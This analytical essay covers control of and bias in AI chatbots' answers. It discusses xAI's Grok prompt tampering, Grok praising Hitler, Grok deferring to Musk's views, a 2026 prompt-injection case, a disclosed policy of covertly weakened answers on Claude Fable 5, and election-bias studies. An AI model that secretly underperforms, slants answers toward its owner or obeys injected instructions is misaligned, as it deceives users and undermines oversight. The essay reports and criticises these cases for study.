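Using several models is most helpful for detecting errors. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the system can stay silent or ask a person. This check fails when all the models accept the same falsehood. Taking the majority verdict is less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

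Developers could publish a model's instructions for judging claims, along with every change to them. This would make it harder to alter answers secretly, though it would not reveal bias from training. Showing the sources behind each answer is equally important, because outsiders could analyse Grokipedia only by counting its citations. The R Street Institute opposes laws that force companies to disclose how their models work, comparing this to making Coca-Cola publish its recipe, and warns that bad actors would exploit the information. The comparison is weak for instructions on judging claims, which a company can publish without revealing how it built the model. The concern about bad actors is more serious, since an influence operation that knew which sites a model relied on would try to get its stories onto them.

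People also need a way to appeal. DiResta found that Grokipedia's entry about her falsely claimed that her team had censored 22 million tweets. She could only send a correction through a suggestion box, and the entry took about two weeks to change. On Wikipedia, she could have presented evidence to human editors in public. A chatbot company could go further and notify users whose earlier answers contained the error, which a newspaper can rarely do. But if the company also decides every appeal, the process does little to limit its power.

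Outside auditors would address that better if they can choose the sample themselves. They should test answers to true claims as well as false ones, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. To meet Williams's objection, the auditors should come from organisations that disagree politically, and should publish the cases they could not settle. But a random sample of private chats would expose what people had asked. Auditors could write their own questions instead, but would then lose some of the benefit of random sampling.

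Giving human raters the final decision increases legitimacy the most. DiResta praises Community Notes for keeping people in this role even as models write notes. Raters can also stop a platform's owner from publishing a slanted note, unless the owner changes the scoring rule. However, raters are slow, and they can make the same mistake as one another.

Governments can also capture crowds. Asmolov describes two Russian state-backed projects, Coronafake and Lapsha.Media, that recruited ordinary users to report supposed fakes, including news that contradicted official figures on COVID-19. Requiring agreement between camps offers little protection in a country where one camp cannot safely take part. Raters also cannot review a private chat in advance, so its users depend on the other safeguards and on their own willingness to check.

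## Cases and rules: who has changed what models say, and who may deploy them

The best-documented cases of someone changing what a model tells the public involve Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Between February and July 2025, xAI had to explain four episodes. Most involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before every conversation.

### Grok in 2025

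In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and got it to show its reasoning. They found that its prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had played no part, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. The line probably did not last long, since Grok 3 was only about a week old. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompt. It did, but it also showed that one employee could change what Grok told people about the company's owner.

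On 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) quotes one reply that called the claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts had rejected it. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and users noticed because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. The company admitted that this person had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), but did not say who it was. It promised extra checks and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

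The same week, Grok said it was "skeptical" that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same change caused the statement.

The July episode was worse. Fortune (2025) reported that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. Experts told Czopek that Grok's instructions had probably contributed to these responses.

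xAI blamed other instructions. Its statement, which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), says that a software update late on 7 July accidentally brought back some old lines. One told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and so it echoed extremists in the same thread. Another told it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", so the two explanations are fairly similar. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took Grok offline. If xAI's account is right, publishing the prompt gave little protection, because the company itself thought it had retired the lines that did the damage. US lawmakers later asked xAI, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which checks it had actually added after May.

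xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When he asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when somebody asked about the best type of mango.

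Willison found nothing in the prompt that told Grok to do this. He guessed that when asked for an opinion, the model inferred from its maker's identity that its owner's views were relevant. xAI confirmed this on 15 July. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An owner can therefore influence a model's answers without asking anyone to change them. Willison could see the searches only because Grok displayed them.

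The New York Times tested how prompt changes affected Grok's political answers between May and July 2025. The Decoder reports that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On social issues they still leaned left, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that they had moved further left.

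### Cases from 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would, without telling users, weaken its answers to requests about building advanced AI. For sensitive requests about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

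These limits concerned technical help, not public facts, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. But the same method could make a chatbot less helpful on a political subject, and a user who got a vague answer about a cathedral fire would have no reason to suspect it. Outsiders can also interfere. In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk, which its account blamed on "prompt injection", meaning instructions that someone inserts into the text a model reads (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026)).

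These cases show that such changes happen, but not how often. Nearly all came to light through a readable prompt, an absurd answer, a displayed search or a company's own disclosure. A small, consistent slant in sensible-sounding answers would produce none of these signs. Grok may also appear so often because it answers in public, where thousands of people can take screenshots, so having fewer known scandals does not show that another company interferes less.

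Systematic tests can find slants that no individual user would notice. In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked two models, through their developer interfaces, whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked three times per election and told the models not to evade the question. According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97%). When Grok 4.7 did so, it picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92%). These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's.

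The models' preferences seemed to have different origins. With search turned off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in only 43. Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, concludes that GPT's choice is largely fixed by training, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers. If Parikh is right, an owner could change Grok's politics more easily than GPT's, since changing a search tool takes much less work than retraining a model. Begeek adds that requests to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may be harmless, but they prevent outsiders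 from checking everything the model receives.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use. The public versions of both chatbots did refuse the question, although Parikh says simple rewording got around the refusals. Choosing a candidate also differs from judging a fact, so a model with strong party preferences might still correctly identify the colour of a roof.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. Just before the midterm elections, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Any constant political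 lean in the judges would affect both sets of answers equally, so it could not produce this difference. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and it could arise without anyone at OpenAI favouring either party. It was far too small for a user to detect from one conversation.

### Pressure from governments

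Governments can also change what models say, and China does it by law. Its interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 tests for this by requiring developers to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These rules help explain the refusals that Lin and Blachez found in Chinese chatbots, and the limit on unnecessary refusals makes the censorship less obvious to ordinary users.

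In journalists' tests that Asmolov cites, Russian models more often evaded a question, for example by claiming neutrality, while Chinese ones tended to repeat the official account. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, which the head of the state news agency TASS says uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement of intent, not proof that the system works. Even so, it shows that a government can describe its own influence operation as AI fact-checking.

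The United States uses its power as a customer to influence what models say. An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Much of the order is unobjectionable, such as the requirement that models be accurate and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. But it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma", so the government is taking a side on a disputed question while demanding neutrality from models. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to adopt procedures. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts or specifications, which is useful transparency whatever one thinks of the order.

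The order does not regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public. But a company that sells to both the government and the public may prefer to maintain one model, and may worry about losing government contracts. The New Republic argues in an opinion piece that this gives the administration control over what chatbots say. It points out that the government stopped buying from the one AI company that had refused the Pentagon, and gave its cheapest deal to the maker of Grok shortly after the Hitler posts. These examples show that politics can affect purchasing, but the Pentagon dispute was about military uses of AI, not chatbots' answers. Neither example shows that a company changed an answer to please the government.

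American officials have also put pressure on the people who supply models with evidence. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. Later that month, the department announced entry bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the heads of organisations that track disinformation and online hate. One of the five, Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States and obtained a temporary court order against his detention.

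*Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Republican politicians also put pressure on Wikipedia, demanding the names of its volunteer arbitrators and pushing to overturn its rules on reliable sources. Chatbots draw heavily on Wikipedia, so changing those rules would affect many companies' models without anyone contacting the companies.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude set similar standards for answers. OpenAI wants its models to give most weight to the best-supported views and never to steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who has to serve people on all sides of politics. It wants Claude to present contested questions fairly and normally keep its political opinions to itself, but to state clear evidence plainly even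 if some people dislike it.

The constitution also counts paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as deception. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic asks it to help them reason for themselves and not make them dependent on it. A model can follow that instruction by showing its evidence, though people may not read it.

xAI's prompt from July 2025 told Grok to search for sources representing "all parties" to a controversy. That is a rule about balance, and it does not say how much weight each source deserves. The later demand for "independent analysis" guards against deference to Musk but sets no standard of accuracy.

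Separate usage policies govern customers, and these matter more for a ministry or charity that wants to run a campaign. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans spam, impersonation, deception and political campaigning. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Google's policy of December 2024 bans customers from deceptively claiming that a person alone created what its models generated. None of these policies exempts deception for a good cause. Anthropic relaxes some restrictions for selected government agencies, but said in 2024 that its ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply to them.

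The table applies these rules, together with the platform rules and laws discussed below, to the five forms of deployment.

| Form | Developers' rules | Platform rules and disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Allowed, if accurate and even-handed | Users must know that they are dealing with AI, which is usually obvious |
| Public fact-check on request | Allowed on the same terms | Allowed where the platform permits the bot |
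| Note that people must rate | Allowed | X permits it and marks the note as AI |
| Unsolicited labelled message | Unclear; bans on spam and political campaigning may apply | The label meets most disclosure duties, but reply bots need the platform's permission |
| Undisclosed persona | Forbidden | Breaks platform rules and usually EU law; US law has large gaps |

Unsolicited messages are the difficult case. All three companies would probably accept a health charity's advert about a false cure. A defence ministry's advert that warns voters about Russian claims two weeks before an election looks much more like campaigning, even if every word is true. Tailoring messages to their audience makes the judgement harder. OpenAI's Model Spec generally allows persuasive political writing, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views. A reply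 that addresses the reasons someone has given for a belief should be allowed. The Zurich team's use of a model to guess strangers' ethnicity and politics would be hard to defend.

Usage policies bind customers and don't stop a developer from running its own campaign. A company can also change, or fail to keep, the promises it makes in documents about model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise, yet five months after publishing it the company arranged for Fable 5 to give weakened answers without saying so. Publication still helped, because critics could hold the company to a stated standard, and the company reversed the policy almost at once.

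### Disclosure law and platform rules

The European Union has the broadest disclosure law. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it. Providers must add machine-readable marks, like the watermark that exposed the rooftop pictures, to generated content, though legislators allowed more time for systems already on the market.

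The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who approved every comment by the invented churchgoer from Thessaloniki might try to use this exception, although accepting editorial responsibility would be hard for someone who wants to stay hidden. Avoiding disclosure would be harder if the persona answered people automatically, because the duty to tell people they are talking to AI has no such exception. Neither rule requires disclosing who is paying for the campaign, which readers may care about more than whether a machine wrote the text.

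Platforms set stricter conditions. X's automation rules require its permission for AI reply bots and generally forbid automated replies to people who have not asked for them. Meta removes networks of fake accounts for their behavior, even if their posts are true. Rand's proposal to have models answer conspiracy theories where people post them therefore needs the platform's cooperation. A developer that also runs a platform needs no permission from outside the company.

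The United States has no general federal law requiring bots to identify themselves. California has banned undisclosed bots since 2019, but only when someone uses them to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. A persona that argued about who bombed a monastery would normally fall outside that law. A broader law would face constitutional objections. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual disclosures in advertising, but in *McIntyre* (1995) it protected people who hand out anonymous political leaflets. A requirement to label an account as automated is more likely to survive than a requirement to reveal who is speaking or how a model judges claims, though the Court has not decided how either precedent applies to AI.

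American law limits the government more clearly than it limits companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Officials may still try to persuade companies, but persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion when the government is a large customer. Officials could probably ask OpenAI publicly to correct a false answer, but they probably could not lawfully threaten to cancel unrelated contracts unless it changed the answer.

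The government may also speak for itself, so it could pay for labelled messages that counter a foreign operation, but it may not hide that it is the source. Congress has long barred agencies from spending money on unauthorised propaganda, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies this ban to messages that conceal an agency's role. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by having supporters post a message about clean water on social media without identifying the agency as its author. Those supporters were real people who had agreed to post the message, so a federal agency that wrote it for invented people would have an even weaker defence.
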